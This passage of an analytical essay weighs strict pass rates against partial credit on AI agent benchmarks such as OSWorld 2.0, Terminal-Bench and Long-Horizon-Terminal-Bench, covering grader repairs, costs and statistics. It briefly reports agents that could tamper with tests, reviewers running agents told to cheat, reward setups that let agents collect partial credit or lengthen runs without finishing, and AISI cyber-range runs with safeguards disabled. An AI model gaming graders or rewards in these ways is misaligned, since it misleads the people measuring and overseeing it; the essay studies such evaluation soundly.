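By this estimate, the repairs account for about a fifth of the rise in partial scores. The effect may vary between models, since Fable 5 rose 6.8 points, from 66.1% in the July comparison to 72.9% in September. Both gains are larger than Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5. Anthropic warned that its September results were not directly comparable with those from earlier releases.

Strict pass rates could be even more sensitive to repairs, because one faulty check is enough to fail a run. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 twice at maximum effort, with 31.4% strict and 68.3% partial in one entry and 44.3% and 77.7% in the other. The leaderboard doesn't explain the difference. If the lower entry comes from the June release and the higher one from a later release, grading repairs added more to the strict pass rate (12.9 points) than the step from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 did (10.8). The entries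 might differ for some other reason, but this possibility is a good reason not to attribute the whole rise from 20.6% to 41.7% to the models.

Anthropic's own fixes may also have inflated its models' scores. Correcting a broken grader makes a benchmark more accurate, and Anthropic reported the faults to the developers. However, a laboratory probably examines its own models' failures most closely, so it is more likely to notice a grader that rejects its model's correct answer than one that accepts a wrong answer. Fixing only the first kind of error raises the score. Anthropic limited this problem by testing three of its models under the same conditions, but it did not rerun GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol.

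OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude scores from the official settings, not from Anthropic's modified tasks and grading. Astra scored 72.6%, 2.4 points ahead of the 70.2% that Opus 5 scored in a run by the benchmark's developers. Using the 75.4% from Anthropic's September card would instead put Opus 5 ahead by 2.8 points.

On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra's published partial score is 72.6% on the offline subset, while Fable 5.1's, from September, is 77.9% on the full set with Anthropic's fixes, so the two are not directly comparable. The later OSWorld 2.1 results are a better guide because both models were tested on the same offline subset, where Fable 5.1 scored 83.5% and Astra 79.5%. Scores can also change considerably between editions, as Astra's offline score did when it rose 6.9 points from 2.0 to 2.1. Fable 5.2's 89.3% should therefore be compared with Fable 5.1's score on OSWorld 2.1,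 not its score on 2.0.

Laboratories also combine repeated runs in different ways. Anthropic averaged five runs in both system cards. According to Steel.dev, Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon on the offline subset is the best of three runs, which is usually higher than their average.

The gap between the two versions of LHTB is larger than any of these. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on both, and its soft pass rate rose from 15.2% to 41.6%. On the tasks that come mostly from the original benchmark, its passes rose from seven of 46 to 14 of 47. The results do not separate the effects of the repairs, the longer time limit and the harness's added feedback. The rest of the increase comes from the reconstruction tasks, of which Sol passed 60%.

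GPT-6 Astra passed 27.7% of the mostly original tasks in version 2.0, slightly less than Grok 4.5 had passed in the first version with half the time. The 20-point difference between their headline scores, 48.1% for Astra and 28.3% for Grok 4.5, is therefore no evidence that Astra is better at the original kind of task, and it would be wrong to describe it as three months of progress. The comparison doesn't show that Grok 4.5 is the better model either, because the repairs may have made some tasks harder by closing loopholes.

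### Conclusions drawn from the first low scores

The June scores were a poor basis for predicting that progress would stall. In July, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) cited the 20.6% score and called the reliance on larger models and more tokens "a dead end". Two months later, Anthropic reported twice that completion rate for a general-purpose model that still worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. Even on the lower of Snorkel AI's two entries, Opus 5 completed about 50% more tasks than Opus 4.8.

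Steelman Labs also argued that agents use compute-heavy reasoning to work around the graphical interface. Higher scores do not rule this out, because OSWorld 2.0 grades the final state, which a newer model could reach by the same workarounds.

Yuan and colleagues argued more carefully that current agents were "still far from professional-level computer use", and that progress would depend less on longer budgets or larger models than on agents that keep track of the task and catch their own errors. They were right that agents did not need more steps, since scores rose while the limit stayed at 500. It is harder to tell whether newer models improved because they are larger or because they keep better track of the task. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at taking in new requirements without losing the original request, which fits the prediction, but the company did not report separate OSWorld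 2.0 scores for tasks that test this.

"Professional-level" is also hard to define as a score. Students who tried the much shorter tasks in the first OSWorld failed more than a quarter of them. Skilled users would do better, but they probably wouldn't score perfectly on workflows that take an hour or more and have 27 checkpoints. An agent that completes 42% of OSWorld 2.0 may therefore be closer to a professional than its score suggests.

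Yuan and colleagues found that, among the models they compared, higher completion came only with a steep increase in tokens. A month later, a new model, Opus 5, had changed the comparison. At its lowest reasoning setting, it scores about the same on Snorkel AI's leaderboard as Opus 4.8 at its highest. Its two entries are 22.3% strict with 54.9% partial and 18.8% strict with 59.1% partial, against 20.6% strict and 54.8% partial for Opus 4.8. In OpenAI's timing simulations, GPT-6 Astra also scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in less time, taking roughly 40 minutes per task instead of roughly 75. Extra reasoning may still be an expensive way to improve any one model, but that relationship doesn't predict what the next model will cost to run.

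Yuan and colleagues also reported that completion fell toward zero on the longest workflows. The newer totals only partly test this. People need more than an hour for 69.6% of the tasks, which leaves about 33 shorter ones. In June, an agent could have reached 20.6%, or about 22 tasks, by finishing only shorter tasks. Fable 5.1's 41.7% is about 45 tasks, so at least 12 of them must take people more than an hour, if the August release kept a similar mix of lengths. The totals don't show whether any of those tasks would take a person four or five hours.

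In two papers on LHTB, Li and colleagues write that long-horizon execution "remains a central bottleneck", first when the best model passes 28.3% of the tasks and again when the best model passes 48.1% of a different set. They say the pass rates suggest this, but neither paper gives a pass rate that would count against it. Since the conclusion fits both results, it needs support from the runs themselves, where a researcher can see what stopped the agent.

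## The case for counting only finished tasks

Terminal-Bench grades every attempt as a success or failure and ranks agents by the share that succeed. Yuan and colleagues wrote an average of 27 checkpoints for each OSWorld 2.0 task, yet they treat the strict pass rate as their primary measure. Both choices suit someone who has little use for a mostly finished job. The scores and costs of long runs also give some support to counting only finished tasks, although a few of the most striking figures depend on how the benchmarks were run.

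### Benchmarks that put completion first

When Terminal-Bench 3.0 came out in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 34.4%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5. After each attempt, the evaluation software copies the agent's work into a separate container, where the grader runs. This prevents many kinds of tampering with the tests and lets the team regrade old runs after correcting a faulty test.

Version 4.0 followed in August with 66 tasks. Terminal-Bench had fixed 19 tasks and removed eight because the newest models always solved them, models refused them, or their solutions had become public. Every task now has a limit of eight hours, which frontier models rarely reach. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists Claude Opus 5.5 as passing 64.8% of trials, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as passing 58.2% each. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* includes newer models, with Kimi K3.1 Pro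 at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. Version 4.1 keeps the same tasks and updates the graders. According to Snorkel AI, an entry named Copilot Fusion leads it with 71.2%.

Better models account for most of the rise since July. Between versions 3.0 and 4.0, GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.9 points and Opus 4.8 gained 2.5. Fable 5 gained 10.7, so the repairs and longer limits may have helped some models much more than others.

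The Terminal-Bench team doesn't argue against partial credit in its posts on these releases, but counting only finished tasks has a practical advantage, because nobody has to decide how much credit a partial solution deserves. The team's run command for version 4.0 makes five attempts at each task, for a total of 330 trials. An agent that solves a task in three of its five attempts scores 60% on that task, which is an estimate of how often it would finish.

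A pass-fail grader is also easier to check. In Snorkel AI's blog post *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), one of the benchmark's reviewers explains that every reference solution must score 1.0 and an agent that does nothing must score 0.0. Reviewers also run agents that are instructed to cheat. A grader that gives partial credit needs the same checks, and its developers must also justify every score in between.

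The Terminal-Bench team also applied this approach to other people's benchmarks. For *Harbor-Index*, the team started with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks and kept 82 that were difficult but not broken. Some of the original benchmarks give graded scores, so the team used cutoffs to turn those scores into successes and failures when selecting tasks. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, passes 25.6% of the final set.

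Harbor-Index reports partial progress in failed runs but leaves it out of the score. Its developers had a model judge review 1,414 runs, and the judge identified 1,232 genuine failures. In 444 of these the agent ran out of time or tokens without submitting an answer, in 361 it came close to a correct answer, and in 427 its answer was far off. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on about 11% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 on 32%, so two models with low pass rates can fail in quite different ways.

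### When nearly correct work has no value

A company can't pay an expense claim with one wrong amount. A repaired climate pipeline that misreads one renamed field could do more harm than the broken one, because it runs without an error message and produces plausible but wrong heatwave figures. A score of 0.9 for either result would wrongly imply that the user had received nine-tenths of what they needed.

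Some benchmarks for professional work have scoring rules based on this reasoning. Artificial Analysis runs a version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of 120 private legal tasks. A document that meets every item on the marking scheme still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, an invented statement that matters to the work.

Other kinds of work tolerate errors better. Artificial Analysis also runs AutomationBench-AA, which covers workflows in business software and scores the share of objectives an agent completes without violating a guardrail. If an agent had to update 20 customer records and got 18 right, those 18 would still be useful. On OSWorld 2.0, 30 of the 108 tasks involve substantial editing of images, video, audio or 3D models, and a user could often correct one wrong setting by hand. The strict pass rate treats every checkpoint as essential, which is right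 for the amount in an expense claim but probably too severe for some others.

Snorkel AI describes a compromise that combines partial credit with "hard gates", requirements that an output must meet whatever else it gets right. In the expense claim, a wrong amount could reduce the score to zero, while a missing note might lower it by a few points. This would match the user's interests more closely than a strict pass or a plain average, but developers would have to decide which requirements are essential for each task.

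Grading errors affect strict pass rates more than averages, and they are hard to remove completely. After several rounds of repairs to Harbor-Index, the judge still found 39 runs that had failed because of faults in the grader or the infrastructure, compared with 134 genuine passes. If all 39 had passed, the number of successes would be 29% higher, though this is an upper limit because some might have failed anyway.

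A strict pass rate also doesn't remove the need to check the work. Someone who gives 100 tasks to an agent with a 20% pass rate can expect about 20 finished results but doesn't know which ones, because agents often stop as though they had finished when they had not. The finished results are fully valuable only if the user can identify them, which may require checking all 100.

### What extra tokens bought on OSWorld 2.0

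A second reason to focus on completion, according to Yuan and colleagues, is that strong agents easily earn partial credit but then have trouble finishing. Claude Opus 4.8 produced about six times as many output tokens per task as GPT-5.5. Its mean partial score was 5.3 points (11%) higher, and it completed 58% more tasks, with a strict pass rate of 20.6% compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.5.

The table gives the June results for six models. The top three batched their tool calls, and the others took one action at a time. Dividing the cost per task by the strict pass rate gives the cost per finished task.

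| Model | Output tokens per task | Strict pass rate | Mean partial score | Mean score on unfinished tasks | Cost per task | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 224,000 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 150,000 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37,100 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 185,900 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% | $22.30 | $269 |
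| Kimi 2.6 | 63,000 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% | $6.60 | $143 |
| MiniMax M3 | 70,800 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% | $2.40 | $52 |

Opus 4.7 is an even clearer example than Opus 4.8. It finished more tasks than GPT-5.5 but had a slightly lower partial score, so a ranking by partial score would put GPT-5.5 ahead. Opus 4.7 also used four times as many output tokens. Yuan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 used a few thousand tokens for each of its first 14 percentage points of completion, while the Opus models used roughly 25,000 to 30,000 for each additional point.

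The mean scores on unfinished tasks extend the earlier calculation for Opus 4.8 to the other models:

mean partial score = strict pass rate + (1 − strict pass rate) × mean score on unfinished tasks

For GPT-5.5, this gives 0.495 = 0.130 + 0.870 × 0.42, so the two models earned almost the same average credit on the tasks they left unfinished. If GPT-5.5 had completed 20.6% of the tasks and still averaged 42% on the rest, its partial score would have been 53.9%. Finishing more tasks therefore accounts for about 4.4 points of the 5.3-point gap between the models, and greater progress on unfinished tasks for the other 0.9.

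This calculation divides the scores correctly, but it doesn't prove that the models make progress equally well. Opus 4.8 finished about eight more tasks than GPT-5.5, and those were probably not its hardest, so the tasks it left unfinished are probably harder on average. Suppose Opus 4.8 finished everything that GPT-5.5 did, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.9 on the eight extra tasks. GPT-5.5 would then have averaged about 38% on the 86 tasks that neither model finished, compared with 43% for Opus 4.8. In that case Opus 4.8 would be better at making progress as well as at finishing. Scores for the individual tasks would show whether this is so.

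The 7.6-point gap in strict pass rates is also uncertain. If each model attempted each task once, the gap's standard error from chance alone would be about five points, so the gap could shrink considerably in a second run. Comparing the models task by task would reduce the uncertainty, but that requires results for each task, not just the totals.

Another weakness of the token figures is that they compare different models rather than the same model with more tokens. GPT-5.5 stayed near 14% whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps, so a larger step budget alone did not turn its partial progress into finished work. Opus 4.8 may be better at finishing tasks. The sixfold difference also applies only to output tokens. Opus 4.8 cost 2.8 times as much per task as GPT-5.5, a much smaller multiple but still a steep price for 7.6 points.

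Partial credit is also hard for some models to earn. MiniMax M3 wrote nearly twice as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and earned less than half as much partial credit. The low scores of weaker models suggest that most checkpoints require real progress. The argument for counting only finished tasks is stronger among the leading agents, where partial scores are close together and strict pass rates differ more.

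### Successes concentrate in some tasks

Opus 4.8 had a mean partial score of 54.8% and a strict pass rate of 20.6%, meaning it satisfied every checkpoint on about one task in five. If it had an independent 54.8% chance of satisfying each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints, it would satisfy all of them about once in 11 million tasks (0.548^27 ≈ 0.00000009). With independent checkpoints, a strict pass rate of 20.6% would require a 94.3% chance at each one (0.943^27 ≈ 0.206), and the mean partial score would then be about 94%.

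Successful checkpoints must therefore cluster. Some of the clustering probably comes from early mistakes that spoil several checkpoints in the same run, but it could also arise because some tasks are much easier than others. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of satisfying each checkpoint on 27% of the tasks, and a 38.5% chance on the remaining 73%. Even if the checkpoints within each task are independent, its mean partial score will be 54.8% and its strict pass rate 20.6%, matching Opus 4.8's results.

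Real scores are more spread out than in this example. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%, which would almost never happen if checkpoints were independent and each had a middling chance of being passed. Task length also contributes to the spread. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed more than 10% of tasks lasting 137 to 163 minutes, and none finished a longer one. Yuan and colleagues report that partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks, so someone who looked only at the mean could miss how rarely agents finished them.

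Readers can't work out clustering from the mean partial score, which is a good reason to report the strict pass rate. Clustering also matters to users, because an agent that finishes one task in five is better if it is dependable on certain kinds of work and nearly useless on others than if it has a one-in-five chance at everything. Telling these cases apart requires repeated attempts at the same tasks, as on Terminal-Bench.

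The same figures make the nearly correct expense claim a less representative example of a failed run. Small, independent slips could hold a capable agent to a strict pass rate of 25%, but its partial score would stay near 95%. The unfinished runs of Opus 4.8 average 43%, so most of them must fall well short of a claim with one wrong field, though a single early mistake may have caused many of the lost points. Users would get even less from such runs, which strengthens the case for ignoring them. The low average also makes it harder to argue that strict grading mainly punishes trivial errors.

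### Partial credit in training

Developers can use the same kind of score to train an agent through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and a reward strengthens the behavior that earned it. If partial credit is easy to earn, the model might learn to earn it without finishing the task. *StructRL* (2026), a study of models that control robots, provides some evidence for this. The success rate was 50.4% with an average of five rewarded subtasks per task, but 44.1% with an average of 14 subtasks and a fixed reward for each. Limiting the total reward from the 14 subtasks recovered about 3.6 percentage points, which suggests that the agent had been getting too much credit for intermediate steps.

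Rewarding only finished tasks can fail too. *T1* (2026) describes training a terminal agent on tasks that were often too hard for it to complete. Under an all-or-nothing reward, unfinished runs received zero even when they met some requirements, and successes were too rare for the model to learn much from them. So the developers switched to a reward based on the number of checks the agent passed.

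These results are consistent if partial rewards help a model that seldom finishes tasks but steer it away from finishing when they outweigh the reward for doing so. They suggest one reason to publish a strict pass rate for models trained on partial credit, since those models' partial scores could improve without an equal improvement in finished work. Neither experiment shows which score a benchmark should publish.

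### The cost of unfinished runs

In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went to tasks it did not solve. Li and colleagues estimate that GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 on a solved task and $664 on an unsolved one. They also divided each model's total spending by the number of tasks it solved, and the results ranged from $19 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for Astra. Someone who pays for completed work also has to pay for the failures, and a mean partial score leaves out that expense.

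Across all the models, the third hour of the runs accounted for 51% of the spending but 21% of the solutions. A solution found in the third hour cost $708, compared with $90 for one found in the first.

Cost per finished task is a useful measure, but an agent with a low figure isn't necessarily a good choice. MiniMax M3 has the lowest figure in the OSWorld 2.0 table, $52, but it finishes only about five of the 108 tasks, so its low price doesn't help a user who needs the other 103. Choosing Opus 4.8 over Opus 4.7 costs $38.80 more per attempted task and raises the completion rate by 2.4 percentage points, which works out to about $1,600 for each additional finished task. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a difference of two or three tasks.

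Newer models have made finishing tasks much cheaper in some cases. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6.1 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% pass rate, but its full run costs about $600, compared with $3,300 for Astra. Claude Sonnet 5 passes 12.4% of trials at a cost of $9,600, so each success costs about 75 times as much as one from GPT-6.1 Sol. Dividing each total cost by the number of finished tasks makes these differences much easier to see, though a partial score would not change the order of the three totals.

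The range of 83% to 99% is a weaker argument than it seems, because it depends largely on when runs end. The harness stops a run once the work passes but lets an unsuccessful run continue for up to three hours. Astra's median solved run took 24 minutes. If every minute had cost the same and every unsolved run had lasted three hours, the unsolved runs would have accounted for about 90% of Astra's spending, even though they were only slightly more than half of the tasks.

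A user could stop runs earlier. In the timing analysis by Li and colleagues, Astra solved 36 tasks, 34 of them in the first hour, so ending every run after an hour would have lost two solutions and avoided most of the cost. The same rule would be a poor choice for slower models. Hy4's median solution took 121 minutes, and 42% of all solutions came after the first hour.

The dollar amounts are probably too high as well. An agent resends its history to the model at each step, and providers usually charge less for text the model has recently processed. Li and colleagues did not apply this discount. Their estimate for Astra is about $10 per million tokens, the full price OpenAI charges for input, whereas Astra's run on Terminal-Bench 4.0 cost about $2.20 per million. The harnesses and tasks differ, but a gap this large suggests the discount matters. It would reduce the cost of the third hour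 in particular.

Faulty tasks also account for some of the tokens used in failed trials. Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the repaired version 2.1 in *Benchmarks as Software*. On the tasks that changed, 28.8% of the tokens in failed trials had gone to work that the repaired benchmark showed was solvable. Those tokens counted as wasted partly because the original task or grader was wrong. The figure covers only the 28 repaired tasks, so it can't be applied to failed trials in general.

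An unfinished run can also have value after it stops. Li and colleagues found that, for every model, unsolved runs had a higher average score after three hours than after one, so some of the extra time produced further progress. *SPROUT* (2026) presents a way to reuse such progress when training software agents. The method saves snapshots of the files and the conversation during a run, then restarts a failed attempt from an intermediate point. A grader helps choose the restart point, so the method is practical in training but harder to use on a real expense claim.

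A person can sometimes finish a task that an agent leaves incomplete. Suppose the task takes a person 96 minutes, which is about the median for OSWorld 2.0, and the agent stops with a partial score of 0.43. If the score matches the share of human work done, the agent has done about 41 minutes of the work. The person saves time only if understanding and checking that work takes less than 41 minutes. At a score of 0.9, the possible saving rises to about 86 minutes, so a nearly finished run is much better to hand over than an average one.

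Checking unfinished work could take considerable time. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that even the strongest general-purpose models identified the first mistake in only a minority of long trajectories. A person who knows the work may do better, especially if the error is obvious, such as a wrong supplier or a missing attachment. But that person won't have the benchmark's grader or a list of failed checkpoints. To show what unfinished work is worth, researchers would have to compare how long people take to complete it with how long they take to do the task from scratch.

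## The case for partial credit

Li and colleagues' main argument for the grading in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench (LHTB) is that unfinished work can be informative for someone who compares or trains models, even if it has little value to a user. Pass rates put very different runs in the same category, and they leave little to compare when most models pass only a few tasks.

### What pass rates hide on LHTB

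For the 782 runs on the first version of LHTB, the counts that Li and colleagues report give the following distribution.

| Partial score | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 318 | 40.7% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 83 | 10.6% |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 22 | 2.8% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 68 | 8.7% |
| 0.95 or more | 50 | 6.4% |

A pass rate treats the first 732 of these runs as equal failures. Li and colleagues count the 491 runs that scored between 0.05 and 0.95 as real partial progress. This count is generous, because about two-thirds of those runs scored below 0.5, and a score of 0.1 might reflect little more than a correctly formatted output file.

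The near-misses are better evidence. There were 90 of them, compared with 50 passes, and most were close to the threshold. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.85 would more than double the number of passes, to 118, so the result depends heavily on where the developers set the threshold.

Li and colleagues describe near-misses as runs that fail at the last few steps or checks, but a high score doesn't show that a run failed only at the end. In one LHTB task, the agent acts as outside counsel on four legal matters, with about 600 documents and 70 stages. If every stage counted equally, a score of 0.85 would mean about ten wrong answers, and they could come at any stage.

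Some tasks have no last step. Li and colleagues' main example is Kimi K2.6, which passed no tasks but had five near-misses. It scored 0.94 on building a program that tests as much of another program's code as possible, 0.90 on scheduling cloud computing cheaply and 0.89 on speeding up a simulation of gravity. All three tasks required the agent to improve a quantity, and a result slightly short of the target would still be useful. In another task, the agent plays chess against Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human, and is scored on how long it survives. Partial credit is the natural way to grade that task, since a pass or fail would make little sense.

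However, Kimi K2.6's near-misses are less impressive than they appear. The three above, and a fourth on a security task, all came from the eight tasks on which the average model scored at least 0.5. Kimi K2.6's mean partial score was 0.25, so it must have averaged about 0.17 on the 41 tasks where it had no near-miss.

Li and colleagues expect near-misses to reveal improvement before pass rates do. Kimi K2.7 Code, which came out about two months after K2.6, passed three tasks in the same comparison. This result fits their prediction, but it would be much stronger evidence if K2.6 had nearly finished those three tasks.

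### Credit for failed reconstructions

Li and colleagues score the 30 reconstruction tasks in LHTB 2.0 on a six-stage ladder, which raised the average score from 0.221 to 0.653. The extra credit helps compare models only if some earn more of it than others.

GPT-6 Astra passed 24 of the 30 tasks with a mean score of 0.93, so if its passes earned full credit, its six failures averaged about 0.65. The same calculation gives about 0.60 for the 12 tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol failed, not far above the average of 0.55 for all models. Failed runs apparently averaged more than half credit whether the model was strong or weak. Giving similar credit to every failure raises every model's mean without helping much to distinguish better models from worse ones. The ladder would be more informative if scores on failed runs varied a lot and the better models consistently earned more.

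The tasks that no model solved are clearer evidence that pass rates lose information. LHTB 2.0 has 24 of them, nearly a third of the benchmark. Each adds zero to every model's pass rate, so none of them helps distinguish the models. On 15 of the 24, at least one model scored above 0.2, and partial scores make at least some of these tasks useful for comparison.

### Whether partial scores rank models more reliably

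A benchmark with 46 tasks gives an imprecise estimate of a pass rate. GPT-5.5 passed seven tasks, or 15.2%. If the tasks are treated as a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson) is about 8% to 28%. Grok 4.5 passed 13 tasks, and its interval is about 17% to 43%.

The overlap between the intervals doesn't mean that the models are equally good. Both attempted the same tasks, so it is more useful to compare the tasks that only one of them passed. Suppose Grok 4.5 passed everything that GPT-5.5 passed, plus six more. If neither model were better, a split that one-sided would occur about 3% of the time. But if Grok passed ten tasks that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed four that Grok failed, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. In both cases, Grok passes 13 tasks in total and GPT-5.5 passes seven.

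Partial credit seems to offer a way around the small number of tasks, because each task produces several results. But checks within a task tend to pass or fail together. For n tasks with m checks each, and a correlation of ρ between checks in the same task, a standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent checks that would be equally informative:

effective number = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

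OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks and about 2,900 checkpoints. If the correlation between checkpoints in the same task (ρ) were 0.5, those checkpoints would provide about as much information as 208 independent ones. Splitting the same n tasks into more checkpoints could not raise that number above n/ρ, or 216, but doubling the number of tasks would double it.

The distribution of LHTB scores gives a rough test of how much partial credit helps there. If the runs in each band of the table scored near the middle of that band, the standard deviation of a run's score is about 0.33. With 46 tasks, a model's mean partial score then has a standard error (the typical error from using a limited sample of tasks) of about 5 percentage points. For a model with the average soft pass rate of 6.4%, the standard error of the pass rate is only about 3.6 points.

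The mean partial score is less precise than the soft pass rate, but it spreads the models over a wider range, from 0.10 to 0.51 compared with 0% to 28.3%. Dividing each range by its standard error gives about eight for both measures, so by this estimate partial scores don't separate the 17 models better overall.

Partial scores do help distinguish the weaker models, 14 of which passed between zero and three tasks. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both passed none, but their mean partial scores were 0.25 and 0.10. That gap of 0.15 is about twice the standard error of a difference between two models, so Kimi K2.6 is probably better. Li and colleagues also use partial scores to separate GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, which passed one task each and had means of 0.27 and 0.32. That gap is less than one standard error, so it doesn't reliably show which model is better. Comparing the scores task by task would give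 a more precise answer for both pairs.

The pass rate can be more sensitive than the mean partial score to differences among the strongest models. On LHTB 2.0, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are two points apart in mean partial score but 6.5 points apart in soft pass rate, though neither gap is large for 77 tasks.

Li and colleagues also compared the models' rankings by pass rate and by partial score on the first LHTB. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.74. They conclude that the two scores measure different aspects of performance. That is plausible, but chance would also lower the correlation. So many models are within three passes of each other that a second set of runs could change much of the order by pass rate, and the correlation between the two sets of pass rates might be well below 1. Ties alone would lower the correlation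 only to about 0.98.

A benchmark can also rank models reliably while its scores are unreliable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) separately estimates how well rankings and scores hold up on nine agent benchmarks when the evaluation conditions change. Scores were consistently less reliable than rankings, and on several benchmarks their reliability stayed near zero even as adding tasks made the rankings more stable. Partial credit may therefore help rank models without making a mean score such as 0.51 meaningful outside the exact setup that produced it.

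### Progress before the first completion

Partial credit can also show that models are getting closer to completing a task before any of them succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures this progress with simulated attacks on computer networks. One of these cyber ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

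In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first full completion. Claude Mythos Preview finished three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and had never finished. A pass rate would have stayed at zero until Mythos Preview, even though Opus 4.6 was already completing half of the steps on average.

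The average number of steps completed gave a real but imprecise warning. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. The three complete runs got past the point where the others stopped and continued to the end. Someone who extended the trend in average steps might have expected the first completion to come later than it did.

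The completion rate becomes informative again once models start to finish. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

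Step counts are still useful for comparing weaker models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with older proprietary ones. GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four would have tied at zero if only completions counted. AISI considered these results weaker evidence than those from its larger set of short tasks because it had only a few ranges. It also cautioned that step counts alone don't show whether a run stalled because the model lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't sustain long-horizon planning.

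Completion rates can also change suddenly. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described its hardest range so far. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't solve it in any attempt, while both Astra models, tested with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run. Evaluators who tracked only completions would have seen no sign of progress before the Astra models. But partial credit may be harder to design for this kind of test, because Zero Energy has no planted route through the network and its developers could not list the steps of a known solution.

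The same approach can show progress within a single run. On LHTB 2.0, the mean partial score rose from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end. Of the 693 runs in Li and colleagues' analysis, 267 gained more than 0.05 after the first half hour, and 60 of those went on to pass. A pass-fail check at 30 minutes would have given those 60 the same result as runs that had stalled. However, the early score would help in deciding which runs to continue only if it predicted which ones would eventually finish.

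### Rewarding each satisfied check

Tencent trained its terminal agent, T1, with a reward of P/20, where P is the number of checks the agent passed. *T1* explains that the reward uses the number of checks rather than the share because harder tasks have more checks, so passing 10 of 20 probably takes more work than passing 2 of 4. The first earns a reward of 0.5 and the second 0.1, although both are half of the checks.

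The median training task has four checks, so under this rule an agent that solves one completely earns 0.2, less than it would earn for passing half the checks in a 20-check task. The rule also gives no bonus for finishing, so one might expect it to produce a model that collects partial credit and leaves tasks incomplete.

The results suggest that it didn't. T1's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which counts only finished tasks, rose from 49.4% before this training to 64.0% after it. The 64.0% comes from the best of the versions the developers tested during training, so it may be slightly high. On LHTB, T1's mean partial score rose from 23.6% to 27.9%. The base model, before any of Tencent's training, had scored 18.9%.

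It is unclear how much of the gain came from partial credit. In an earlier run with an all-or-nothing reward, the model reached only 47.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but that run also used different tasks, started from the weaker base model, and lacked a pretrained critic (the part of the training system that predicts rewards). *T1* acknowledges that its comparisons cover the whole training method and don't isolate the effect of the reward.

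The developers guarded against agents that pass only the easy checks mainly by removing tasks that allowed this. They had a language model review the training tasks and rejected any whose checks were too weak to confirm that the agent had achieved the goal. They also rejected tasks that leaked their tests, allowed shortcuts or had requirements missing from the instruction.

The developers also monitored run length, because an agent can keep working just to pass more checks. In experiments with a smaller model, runs had grown longer without limit. During T1's training, the average number of turns doubled from about 10 to 21 and then leveled off.

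Partial credit can also miss an improvement. During T1's training, the average reward leveled off after about 50 steps, but the model's pass rate on Terminal-Bench later rose from about 56% to 64%. The two measures came from different tasks, so they need not have moved together, but a developer who watched only the average reward might have stopped training too early.

### Earlier forms of partial credit

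Benchmarks for language-model agents gave partial credit well before 2026. AgentBoard (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a "progress rate" for tasks such as games, household simulations and web browsing. The rate measures how close the agent came to the goal, often as the share of subgoals reached, and the score is the highest value from the run. An agent that solves half of a puzzle and then ruins it therefore keeps its credit under AgentBoard, whereas LHTB grades the state at the end.

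TheAgentCompany (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software company and divides each of its 175 tasks into checkpoints worth points. Half of a task's score is the share of points earned. The agent gets the other half only if it completes the whole task, so an unfinished task always earns less than half credit.

Under this rule, Claude Opus 4.7 would score about 34% and GPT-5.5 about 31% in the June OSWorld 2.0 results, reversing their order by mean partial score. The rule still gives credit for progress, but at least half of each task's score depends on finishing it.

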